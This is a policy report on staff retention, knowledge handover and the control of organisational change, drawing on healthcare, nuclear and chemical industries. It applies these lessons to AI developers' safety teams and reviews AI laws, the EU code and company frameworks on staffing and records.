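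An extra dollar is a larger percentage raise for an assistant than for a nurse, so comparing the effects per dollar exaggerates the difference between them. A 10% raise would cut turnover by about 0.8 points among assistants and 0.4 among licensed practical nurses. The estimate for practical nurses is uncertain, and the cut could be as large as 1.3 points, so they may respond as much as assistants do. For registered nurses, the data rule out a cut of more than about 0.7 points.

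Homes with high turnover may raise wages because people are leaving, which would hide the benefit of higher pay. Pradhan and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the average wage at other homes in the same county as an instrument. They assumed that a home has to pay more when neighbouring homes do, whatever its own turnover.

But the results went the other way, with homes paying less when their neighbours paid more. This is probably because Pradhan and colleagues compared homes within the same county, where a home that pays more tends to have neighbours with a lower average. If three homes in a county pay $20, $22 and $24, for example, the lowest payer's neighbours average $23 and the highest payer's average $21. The instrument therefore does not clearly measure outside pressure on wages, and the estimate is probably not much better than an ordinary comparison. The ordinary comparison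 found an even smaller effect for assistants, 0.2 points per dollar.

The same data give a rough idea of the role of workload. Homes that provided one more hour of assistants' time per resident per day had assistant turnover about 2.1 points lower, as much as the model predicts from a $6 raise. However, an extra hour would be about 45% more than the average home provides. Low turnover may also lighten the workload, because homes that keep their staff find it easier to fill shifts.

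Registered nurses are the most similar of these groups to AI safety researchers, because they have more training and more choice of employer. But the effect of a raise of a few dollars an hour is weak evidence about the effect of retention bonuses of more than $2 million, which OpenAI reportedly offered.

AI developers also rely on deferred pay, such as shares that an employee receives only after staying for several years. No trials appear to have tested whether it keeps safety staff. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his options would have vested, but his case does not show how often deferred pay works, because the news does not cover people who stay for their shares. Deferred pay might also only delay departures until the vesting date. That would still be useful for safety, because the company would know when to have a successor ready.

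### The English retention programmes

From July 2017 until early 2020, England's National Health Service ran the Retention Direct Support Programme, which tried to keep nurses without raising their pay. The regulator gave each hospital trust figures comparing its leavers with those at other trusts in the region, and invited its managers to a workshop. Officials then helped each trust write a plan. Trusts had no numerical target and chose their own measures, including flexible shifts, recognition for good work, and better training and promotion prospects (University of Surrey, 2025).

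Trusts joined the programme in five groups, so researchers could compare those that had started with those still waiting. For example, if yearly turnover fell from 19% to 18% in the early trusts and from 16% to 15.8% in the waiting ones, the programme's estimated effect would be a reduction of 0.8 percentage points. *Non-monetary Interventions, Workforce Retention and Hospital Quality* (Moscelli, Sayli and colleagues, 2023) used a more elaborate version of this method and found that the programme cut nurse turnover by 0.78 percentage points, a relative fall of 4.49%. This was equivalent to keeping 1,697 nurses and midwives across England, or about 13 at a trust with 1,650.

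The regulator started with trusts that had above-average leaver rates. Some had probably just come off a bad year and would have improved without help, which may have inflated the estimate. Comparing them with waiting trusts removes the effect of national trends but does not fully correct for this.

Moscelli and colleagues also estimated that the programme cut deaths within 30 days of admission by 3.45%, preventing 11,400 deaths. Better retention can explain only a small part of this fall. Even if the programme had kept 1,697 nurses in each of three years, it would have prevented more than two deaths for each nurse kept, whereas the earlier study of English hospitals linked one death to every 13 nurses who left. If the fall was real, the rest must have had other causes, such as better general management or other changes at the same trusts. The researchers used a separate method for deaths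 because they expected other programmes to interfere.

Trusts that chose different measures had broadly similar results, so it is unclear from the study whether promotion prospects worked better than flexible shifts. The figures and the attention from managers may have mattered more than the particular plan. Field experiments cited by Moscelli and colleagues support this. Simply asking shop managers in eastern Europe to do what they could about turnover reduced it. Encouraging police call-handlers to share advice and feel part of a wider community halved resignations. In Turkey, a programme to improve company culture reduced resignations among office workers, who are probably the most similar of these groups to AI researchers.

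NHS England's *People Promise exemplar programme cohort 1 close of programme evaluation report* describes a second English programme, which began in April 2022 with 23 trusts and a list of 28 possible measures. The number of leavers fell by an average of 11.8% at these trusts, according to Healthcare Management's *Staff leaving the NHS among lowest in over a decade*. Fewer people were leaving the health service as a whole by then, so the programme may not have caused the whole fall. NHS England's *People Promise Exemplars* estimates that the programme itself kept nearly 4,500 full-time staff over 20 months. Trusts that introduced more measures improved most, but this may be because well-run trusts were able to introduce more.

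Retaining one group of staff may help to retain another. King's College London's *Staff engagement could be key to reducing turnover in NHS* reports that nurses were more likely to stay at hospitals where managers acted on their feedback and recognised good work. Hospitals that kept more of their senior nurses also kept more of their doctors. If the same is true of safety teams, keeping the experienced engineers whom safety researchers depend on would help a developer keep those researchers, even if the engineers have no safety role themselves.

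### Debriefs, mentoring and overlap

Measures for passing on knowledge have had much less testing in the situation that matters here, when one person leaves and another takes over.

Structured debriefs, in which people who have just finished a task discuss what happened, why, and what to do differently, have the best evidence. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples in 2013 and found that the average person or team with a debrief did better than about three quarters of those without one. But these studies mainly tested whether people learned from their own experience. A safety team that debriefs after every launch will probably run the next one better, while a successor who joins a year later benefits only if someone recorded the discussion in a form they can understand.

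Evidence on mentoring is weaker. Lillian Eby and colleagues concluded in a 2008 meta-analysis that people with mentors had better attitudes, performance and careers, but the differences were generally small. Most people in such studies were not assigned mentors at random, and ambitious people may be better at finding one. The results also concern how the newer person fares, so they do not show how much of the mentor's knowledge would remain after the mentor left.

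There appear to be no controlled trials of overlap, in which a departing specialist and their successor work side by side for a few weeks. The best evidence comes from cases like the sapphire measurement, where physicists from Glasgow succeeded only after working beside an expert from Moscow. There also seems to be no controlled evidence that exit interviews preserve knowledge. Employers mostly use them to ask why someone is leaving, so a departing tester could complete one without mentioning any test.

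Trials of overlap between departing specialists and their successors would be difficult because few specialists leave any one organisation, and their jobs differ. A large developer could still learn something from planned transfers between its own teams. It could choose at random which successors get two weeks with their predecessor and which get only the files, then count how many faults each successor finds in a test that the predecessor knows well.

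### Shift changes and permanent departures

Almost all the handover trials concern the end of a shift, and Landrigan warns that the results may not apply to other kinds of handover. In the 2014 study, a typical spoken handover covered about 11 patients in under half an hour. The incoming doctor already knew how to treat asthma and needed only the latest facts about each child. If the departing doctor forgot something, they could usually sort it out the next day. Both doctors also took part in handovers so often that an observer could correct their mistakes and see whether they improved.

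A specialist who resigns has one chance, without practice, to pass on several years of knowledge, and may be working for a competitor when the first question comes up. The five I-PASS headings would help the invented engineer describe the tests she was running that week, but would not prompt her to explain why she had stopped using the finished model a year earlier, because she would no longer think of it as news. I-PASS is therefore reasonable evidence for how an AI developer should hand over between monitoring shifts, but weak evidence for what it should do in a specialist's last month.

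## How nuclear and chemical operators control staff changes

Nuclear operators try to start preserving a specialist's knowledge years before the specialist leaves. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, developed a system for this in 2002 because it expected many retirements. Its nuclear staff were nearly 47 on average and tended to retire at 55. By 2006, about 35% of them had retired over six years, and TVA expected another 35% to become eligible to retire within five, according to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006).

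In *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passed the idea on to managers elsewhere. It gave fuller guidance in *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017). The South African power company Eskom still uses the same two factors in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024).

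### Scoring the risk of losing knowledge

Managers give each employee two scores from 1 to 5.

| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: difficulty of replacing the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique and unwritten; 3–5 years of training and experience; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, but with some documents or some experts at other sites; 2–4 years |
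| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, but on file or shared with colleagues; 1–2 years |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Covered by up-to-date procedures; less than a year |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; outside recruits need little extra training |

They then multiply the two scores. If the product is 20 to 25, managers should act immediately, which includes making a dated plan for replacing the person and a plan for keeping the knowledge. At 16 to 19, a band that only 16 (4 × 4) can fall in, they should settle how and when to replace the person. At 10 to 15, they should look ahead to how they will fill the post, and below 10 they need only decide whether it will need filling.

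Managers can ask employees when they expect to leave, or estimate the date from age and length of service. TVA has asked its staff since 1999, and about 80% answer. TVA says employees increasingly understand that it uses the answers for planning rather than for decisions about individuals. Line managers set the position factor, but the IAEA wants the plant's management team to review the scores together, because managers tend to rate their best performers as irreplaceable. Even an excellent engineer should get a low score if all their work is on file.

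A fictional plant might score three of its staff like this:

| Employee | Attrition | Position | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump engineer who retires in the spring and is the only person who can hear when a bearing is about to fail | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Water chemist who also retires in the spring, with good procedures and a colleague who knows the work | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Software engineer, aged 34, with no plans to leave, who alone understands the old alarm system | 1 | 5 | 5 |

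The pump engineer comes first. The software engineer's score is in the lowest band, even though the plant would be in serious trouble if she took another job tomorrow. To cover such cases, the IAEA has a separate rule that there should be a plan for keeping the knowledge of anyone with a position factor of 5, whatever their overall score. The rule would matter even more at an AI developer, where few people leave by retiring.

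It also corrects a timing problem. Someone with unique knowledge who is due to leave in the fourth calendar year scores 15, which is below the threshold for immediate action. The score reaches 20 a year later, when that person may have only two or three years left to pass on knowledge that takes three to five years to learn.

Individual scores can also understate the risk when two people with the same knowledge leave together. If the chemist's colleague is also retiring in the spring, each of them scores 15 because the other knows the work, but the plant loses both. The IAEA therefore recommends a second exercise, in which managers list the skills a unit needs and, for each one, how many people it needs and how many it has. In the IAEA's example, a unit needs two people who know the reactor, and the only two it has are about to leave. The bottom row shows one remaining when the entries above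 it leave none, a mistake that is easy to make even with the whole unit on one page.

### Getting knowledge out of an expert

Once managers have decided whose knowledge is at risk, the IAEA suggests that a trained interviewer find out what that person knows, at first asking only for lists, without explanations of how to do anything. The interviewer might ask what the expert would tell a successor if only one day were left to brief them, what the expert had to learn the hard way, whom they call to get something done quickly, and which shortcuts they use to diagnose faults. For each item, the interviewer finds out whether it is on file, who else knows it, how long it takes to learn and what would happen if nobody knew it. If a list already exists in a manual, the expert says where to find it. Managers then choose which items to pursue in detail.

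Asking experts about a past incident can draw out more detail than asking general questions, which often get general answers. If an interviewer asks the fictional pump engineer how she recognises a failing bearing, she may say "by the sound", which is true but doesn't help anyone else recognise one. In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues described in 1989, the expert describes one difficult case. The interviewer then goes back through it, asking what the expert noticed at each point, what else they considered doing and where a novice might have gone wrong. The engineer might remember that on the night she shut down a pump, the hum had changed only while the pump was still cold, so her successor would know to listen before a pump warms up.

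A concept map suits knowledge about how things are connected. The expert and the interviewer write ideas in boxes and join them with labelled lines. For example, a line labelled "causes" might run from "worn bearing" to "low hum", and another labelled "only when" from "low hum" to "cold pump". The expert can see at once if a link is missing or wrong, but nobody can learn from the map what the hum sounds like.

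A successor has to observe the work to learn the steps that an expert no longer notices and so would never mention in an interview. Job shadowing and video recordings, both listed by the IAEA, can capture these steps. Filming works poorly for rare faults because the fault probably won't occur during the recording. Plants can use simulators or walk through the procedure instead.

In paired operation, the successor works beside the expert and gradually takes over while the expert watches. This method takes the most time, but it is the only one of these methods in which somebody checks that the successor can do the job. It resembles the visits through which the Glasgow physicists learned to measure sapphire. The IAEA objects that mentoring passes knowledge from one person to another without leaving a record, so the next successor may have the same problem. The agency recommends combining such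 methods with a written or recorded one.

Some experts would rather not share what they know. They may see it as their own property, or fear losing their status or job once others have it. They are likely to say less if their employer starts the interviews just after announcing job cuts.

### Licence condition 36 and the nuclear baseline

TVA's method deals with departures that managers can foresee. British nuclear operators must also control the changes they make themselves, such as cutting posts or reorganising departments. Under condition 36 of the site licence, an operator must have enough money and people to run the site safely, and must control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. It must grade these changes by their importance for safety and justify them in writing. The full text of the condition is in *LC 36*, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)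 reissued for its inspectors in April 2026.

To judge the effect of a change, an operator must first know what it needs to manage nuclear safety. It therefore keeps a nuclear baseline, a record of the posts, staff numbers and skills required. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* describes the baseline as the foundation for assessing later changes. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), an industry guide that ONR helped to develop, explains how to draw one up.

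The baseline covers everyone whose action or inaction could affect nuclear safety, including people who design, check or challenge the work of others. It describes a fully capable organisation rather than the smallest crew that could shut the reactor down. Its staff numbers must allow for leave, sickness and training. If a task needs the equivalent of four full-time people, and each person is available for it 80% of the time, the baseline should list five people (4 ÷ 0.8).

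Operators then compare the baseline with the staff they have. The forum's guide calls someone a "singleton" if a technical ability depends on that person alone. In its sample table, a department has more staff in total than its baseline requires, because four people do policy work that needs only one. The department still has a problem, because its safety manager is close to retirement and one of its engineers has no possible successor. For skills that are hard to find anywhere, some operators train more people than they need, and some train specialists jointly.

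Even when a post is filled, ONR's inspectors check whether the holder can realistically do the job to the required standard and has enough time for it. They also treat persistent staff shortages, or posts held for long periods by people who are not yet fully qualified, as possible signs that the operator is short of money or unwilling to spend it on safety.

### Grading a change and stopping it

Operators usually sort changes into four categories. The examples below come from ONR's *Organisational change* (2024).

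| Category | Examples | Before the change goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1: major | Sale of the operator; large-scale outsourcing of an important safety function | ONR must formally agree |
| 2: significant | A big cut to a team with a safety role; new shift patterns | The operator gives ONR at least 20 working days' notice and waits if ONR wants to review the change |
| 3: minor | A small cut to a team; responsibilities moving between departments | The operator enters the change in a register, from which ONR can pick cases to review |
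| 4: negligible | Staff leaving when a project ends | As for category 3 |

The grade given to a staff change depends on the harm it could cause if managers planned or carried it out badly, without counting any precautions, so a manager cannot lower the grade by promising to train people later. A qualified person who is independent of the change then challenges the grade. For the most serious changes, the operator also seeks advice from its nuclear safety committee, and its board oversees the work.

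ONR is particularly wary of "salami slicing", splitting one large change into several small ones. A site that wants to cut 40 engineers' jobs could propose eight cuts of five, each of which looks minor. Inspectors check the register for linked changes and expect the operator to assess their combined effect. The same controls apply to the board. One of ONR's examples of a risky change is downgrading the head of safety so that the post is no longer among the company's top managers. Before a British nuclear operator could fold its safety teams into its research department, as OpenAI did in July 2026, it would have to grade and justify the move.

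If ONR thinks a change is unsafe, it can order the operator to halt it, and the operator may not resume without ONR's consent. ONR expects to use this power rarely. Most of its day-to-day control comes from the agreement and notice steps in the table, which operators write into their own procedures. ONR acknowledges that these steps have no formal legal basis of their own. They probably work partly because both sides know ONR can order a halt.

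Condition 36 gives much less protection when an individual resigns, because ONR can stop a company from abolishing a post but cannot stop the holder from leaving. Replacing someone with an equally qualified person does not normally trigger an assessment, because a separate licence condition on competence covers it. This exemption saves much paperwork, but an equally qualified replacement may still lack knowledge that the predecessor never wrote down. ONR's 2026 guide says operators should also use their change procedures to catch any wider safety effects of a replacement. A post that stays empty for more than about four weeks counts as a longer-term absence, and the forum advises treating it as a change.

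### What assessors ask before a post changes

The questions depend on the change. These are the main ones from the forum's and ONR's guides, in simplified form:

- Before cutting a post: Which safety duties does the holder have, including in an emergency? Who will take over each one, and does that person have the time and training?
- Before moving a post: Will the people who rely on the holder still be able to get help quickly? Which working relationships will the move break?
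- Before refilling a post: Is the successor competent already? If not, who will cover the work in the meantime? What important or historical knowledge would leave with the current holder?
- Before any change: What else is changing at the same time? What could go wrong during the transition, as well as afterwards? Could the company reverse the change if it went badly?

To answer the first question properly, assessors usually need to talk to the post holders, which can be awkward when the proposal is to abolish their jobs. ONR notes that many post holders have unique knowledge of how they do their work and what it demands, which an organisation chart does not show.

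Some operators run a hazard and operability study on the reorganisation itself, a type of study Esso never did for the part of its Longford plant that failed. Representatives of the affected groups, led by an independent chair, work through a list of keywords and record what could go wrong, why, and what would prevent it.

The assessment lists what the operator must finish before the change starts, such as training a successor. ONR also expects operators to track early signs of trouble, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, because accidents would reveal a problem too late. If these measures get worse, managers can pause the change at an agreed stage. Afterwards they review whether the change achieved its purpose and update the baseline.

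### Chemical plants

British chemical plants work mostly from guidance instead of a licence condition. The main document is a 2003 information sheet from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE observed in it that many companies controlled organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to equipment, sometimes with fatal results. HSE thought this was because the effects of organisational change were less well understood and there was no generally accepted way to assess them.

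HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* calls the sheet core guidance for sites with major accident hazards. It also recommends a 2001 method for assessing staffing before and after a change. Assessors take a specific emergency and ask whether the people on shift could detect it, work out the cause and bring the plant under control in time. Three people may be enough on a normal night but too few if one of them has to leave the control room to close a valve. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* adds advice on moving specialists away from a site, which it says can limit their chances to work with local staff.

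In the United States, the federal process safety standard requires companies to manage changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but it does not list staffing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the standard, told its inspectors in 2009 that a reorganisation, staffing change or budget cut can fall under the rule if it affects one of the listed items. The rule therefore covers a company that cuts a shift from five operators to four and rewrites its procedures to match. It is much less clear whether the rule applies when a company replaces a veteran with a novice and leaves the procedures unchanged, although that may be the riskier change. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, published guidelines in 2013 that cover organisational changes more fully, but they are voluntary.

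### Evidence and criticisms

There appears to be no study comparing accidents or errors at plants with and without these systems. The IAEA says the scoring method "has proved its usefulness" at a number of nuclear plants, but its evidence is that organisations have adopted the method and are satisfied with it. *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations* (Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues, 2009), an academic account of the method, is not independent either, since Ed Boyles had worked for TVA for 26 years. Serious accidents are too rare to compare, but operators could test whether successors make fewer mistakes when their predecessors had a retention plan.

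The IAEA's suggested measures mostly count activity, such as the number of interviews, reports and visits to a knowledge database. Its example of success is carrying out more than 80% of the retention plans. A plant could do that even if no successor ever read the interview transcripts. Database visits do show whether people are looking for information, but not whether they found what they needed. The IAEA acknowledges that "implementation is often a weak point".

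The people who run these systems acknowledge that paperwork is a problem. The IAEA offers a shorter questionnaire that experts fill in themselves, because the full process can take a lot of time from the people a plant can least spare. The Safety Directors Forum warns that arrangements added only to satisfy a regulator encourage staff to care about the appearance of compliance. It also suggests counting how often managers complete an assessment after they have made the change, which suggests that this does happen.

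Better forms are less useful when the interview happens too late. According to the forum's guide, operators cannot always record an expert's knowledge, or approve a change in advance, when someone leaves at short notice. TVA could plan for retirements because most of its staff told it when they expected to leave. An employer whose specialists resign with a few weeks' notice has to interview them while they still intend to stay, and repeat the interviews as their work changes.

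## What AI laws and company safety documents require

British nuclear operators must assess and justify changes to their safety staff before making them. American state laws on frontier AI don't require this, and neither do the published terms of the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The European Union's code of practice goes further by covering resources and risk culture, but it lets each company judge how many people are enough. Under California's AI law, a developer could leave its head of safety post empty for a year, provided it kept the commitments in its own safety framework.

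### The duty to follow a published framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and incidents. The ninth subject is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Staffing would come under this subject, but each company decides what to write about it.

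A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is also legally unclear what would count as a violation.

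The duty can still put some pressure on developers to keep or replace safety staff. If a framework promises a biological-weapons test before every launch and the only person who can run it resigns, the developer has to find someone else, delay the launch or break the law. The pressure disappears once a successor can run the test, even badly. The fictional engineer's company would have complied with SB 53, because it carried out the promised test and believed the score. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

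SB 53 also gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises about staff. A developer that promises to replace its head of safety within 60 days risks a penalty if it misses the deadline, a risk it would avoid by promising only to maintain suitable governance.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's framework rules, including the clause on internal governance. New York's RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires slightly more than California's law does, because companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but some of its duties, including the duty to have a framework,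 start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Named contacts and senior staff

New York will require each large developer to file a statement naming a point of contact and two substitutes. The company must renew the statement whenever the information in it changes materially, so it would probably have to tell the state if the main contact resigned. Illinois has a similar rule. These are the closest the three state laws come to a rule about vacancies, but the contact's job is to answer officials' questions about the law, so a company can appoint a lawyer with no experience of safety testing.

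New York's Department of Financial Services, which will run the scheme, can add reporting requirements by regulation. It could probably require notice when a head of safety leaves.

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the framework rules. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a clean copy made during the bill's passage, requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules. An auditor who found that nobody held such a post, or that its holder could not delay a launch, would have good reason to report it. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

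The law does not require auditors to examine staffing changes during the year. An auditor who checked only who held each post on the day of the visit would have a one-in-three chance of catching a four-month vacancy. To find vacancies at other times, the auditor would have to ask for the year's staffing history. The law gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, which should include that history.

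### Resources and risk culture in the European code

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

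The code's eighth commitment requires a company to make someone responsible for assuring its board, or an equivalent body, that its risk management is adequate. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving this job to internal auditors, who are already standard in listed companies. Permanent auditors could notice an empty safety post within weeks, whereas an outside firm might visit only once a year.

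The evaluator METR (2025) produced a template for company frameworks, based largely on the code. Its headings include "allocation of appropriate resources", "promotion of a healthy risk culture" and record keeping. A team that has lost half its members may no longer have appropriate resources, so officials could reasonably ask about departures. However, it would be hard to prove that a team had become too small without a list of the posts and skills the company needs, like the baseline that British nuclear operators keep.

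According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Commission's examples of risk culture include leaders who set the tone, staff with enough independence to assess risks without bias, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers respond to. A company could have reporting channels that employees are afraid to use, so an official would need to interview staff to find out. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is partly about whether staff still feel able to speak up.

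### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Later reports list SpaceX in place of xAI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

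The companies have since agreed to deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), they are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for board reviews.

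Several of the six already have safety teams, so the first deadline may change little for them. A company could form a team in December, lose half of it in February and still have met the deadline. The standards for internal controls could address this if they covered vacancies and handovers. They might eventually become compulsory, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding regulation.

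### Who is responsible inside the companies

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. It assigns responsibility to legal entities, with OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for EU purposes. The head of safety systems and the head of preparedness appear only in a list of people who may propose changes to the framework, along with the general counsel and others.

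This arrangement helps when people leave, because the company remains responsible and others on the list can still propose changes. But the framework has no rule for a vacancy in either post. It doesn't name a deputy, set a deadline for finding a successor or require a handover. With such a rule, staff would have known who should make the head of preparedness's decisions while OpenAI was advertising the job in December 2025.

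In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, whose holder makes sure that the company designs and carries out the policy properly. This is a firmer commitment than mentioning the current holder, but it does not limit how long the post may stay empty.

Such promises are rare. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median was 20% for governance, which covered risk culture, decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency.

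The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues scored written promises, so a company with an excellent risk officer would get no credit for that officer if its framework didn't mention the role. They also acknowledge that their standards are demanding for such a young industry. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 75% on governance, so most could promise far more than they do by copying what other companies already have in place.

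In their review, Stelling and colleagues criticized companies for sometimes weakening their commitments without publishing a log of changes and reasons. OpenAI's newer framework addresses this with a promise to publish both within 30 days of any major update, and SB 53 requires a justification within the same period. The framework still does not provide for an executive risk officer or include a section on risk culture. However, it is only a public summary for EU purposes, so the fuller version may cover more.

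### Records of decisions and reasons

SB 53 requires developers to keep the full text of a document for five years if they black out part of it in the version the law makes them publish. The rule does not cover test logs, or a note about why a threshold is 0.80, unless the original document included them. New York and Illinois have the same rule. Illinois also requires developers to keep each full audit report for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards. A successor could learn from these reports what was wrong with the company's controls several years earlier, although developers may restrict what auditors copy or write down.

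OpenAI's own commitment is more useful to a successor. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If the company in the fictional case had followed this rule, the file might have included a warning that a low score would mean nothing if the tester used a model trained to refuse, but only if the engineer had realised that her successor needed to know this.

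After a safety incident, OpenAI may hold a retrospective "if needed to document key learnings", so its staff can decide not to hold one. The company reviews its framework at least once a year. Its non-exhaustive list of reasons for a review includes new laws, new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry, but not the loss of the people who run the safeguards.

### What departing staff may pass on

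SB 53 bans contracts and policies that prevent employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" from reporting serious dangers or violations of the law. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Illinois has similar protections. New York's act has none, although other employment laws still apply there.

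Whistleblower protections help preserve warnings but do little for ordinary know-how. Large developers in California must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, so a warning can reach people who will still be at the company after the employee leaves. An explanation of how to run a difficult test would not usually qualify, because it reveals neither a serious danger nor a violation.

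Neither California's AI law nor the Illinois one mentions former employees, so it is unclear how far they protect someone who speaks up after leaving. They also don't list journalists, rival developers or independent evaluators among the people staff may tell. A non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a former employer, could therefore still discourage a former tester from explaining publicly why a test was unreliable. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that its agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns.

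These limits don't prevent a developer from phoning its own former tester, because it can release the tester from its own confidentiality agreements, though the tester's new employer may object.

### Audits of the whole organisation

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose audits that go further than the Illinois law. Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024. Independent experts would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions, as well as its models. They would see governance records, interview staff and find out how the company allocates its computing power. They could then check a complaint like Jan Leike's that his team was struggling to get enough of it.

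Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring of things that change daily, with extra reviews triggered by new releases or serious incidents. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture thoroughly but only periodically, because these change more slowly. At AI developers, they may change too quickly for periodic audits to keep up, given how often OpenAI has replaced its head of preparedness and reorganised its safety teams.

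The proposal may offer a solution because each finding would state its assumptions and lapse once they stopped being true. For example, an auditor could record that a finding assumes at least two people can run the biological tests. If a resignation left only one, the company would need a new review.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These would protect auditors' independence, but would temporarily keep former safety staff from auditing work they are unusually well qualified to do.

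### Duties and gaps

| Rule or document | Date | Nearest duty on staff or records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Describe "internal governance practices" and follow the published framework | No duty to fill posts or assess departures |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Name three contacts and keep the details current | Contacts need not work on safety |
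| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Have an auditor assess the role and powers of senior staff | No explicit check on vacancies between audits |
| EU code | Rules from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Assign responsibility, provide resources and keep records | No fixed staffing level |
| White House accord | Teams and auditors by December 31, 2026; control standards by January 31, 2027 | Form an internal safety team | Voluntary, with no known duty to keep the team at strength |
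| OpenAI's governance framework | Reviewed at least yearly | Document why the company accepts a model's risks | No rule for vacancies or handovers |

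## Retention, documentation and handover practices for AI developers

AI developers could voluntarily close many of the gaps in these laws and policies by borrowing methods from hospitals, nuclear plants and chemical plants. A developer first has to check whether its own work is similar enough for a method to help.

### What carries over from high-hazard industries

AI developers, like nuclear operators, rely on a few specialists, run systems that nobody fully understands and work under schedule pressure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how schedule pressure contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. Nearby factories needed electricity to meet their quotas, so the plant delayed a safety test for many hours, until late at night. The late shift did not recognise that the delay had left the reactor in a hazardous state. An AI developer could make a similar mistake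 by postponing a test until the people who prepared it had left.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) examines a slower kind of failure, in which people come to accept a breach of a safety standard because it has not yet caused a disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalisation of deviance". Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had recorded erosion of the rubber seals in its booster rockets, but each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable. The night before the 1986 launch, engineers argued against flying in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died.

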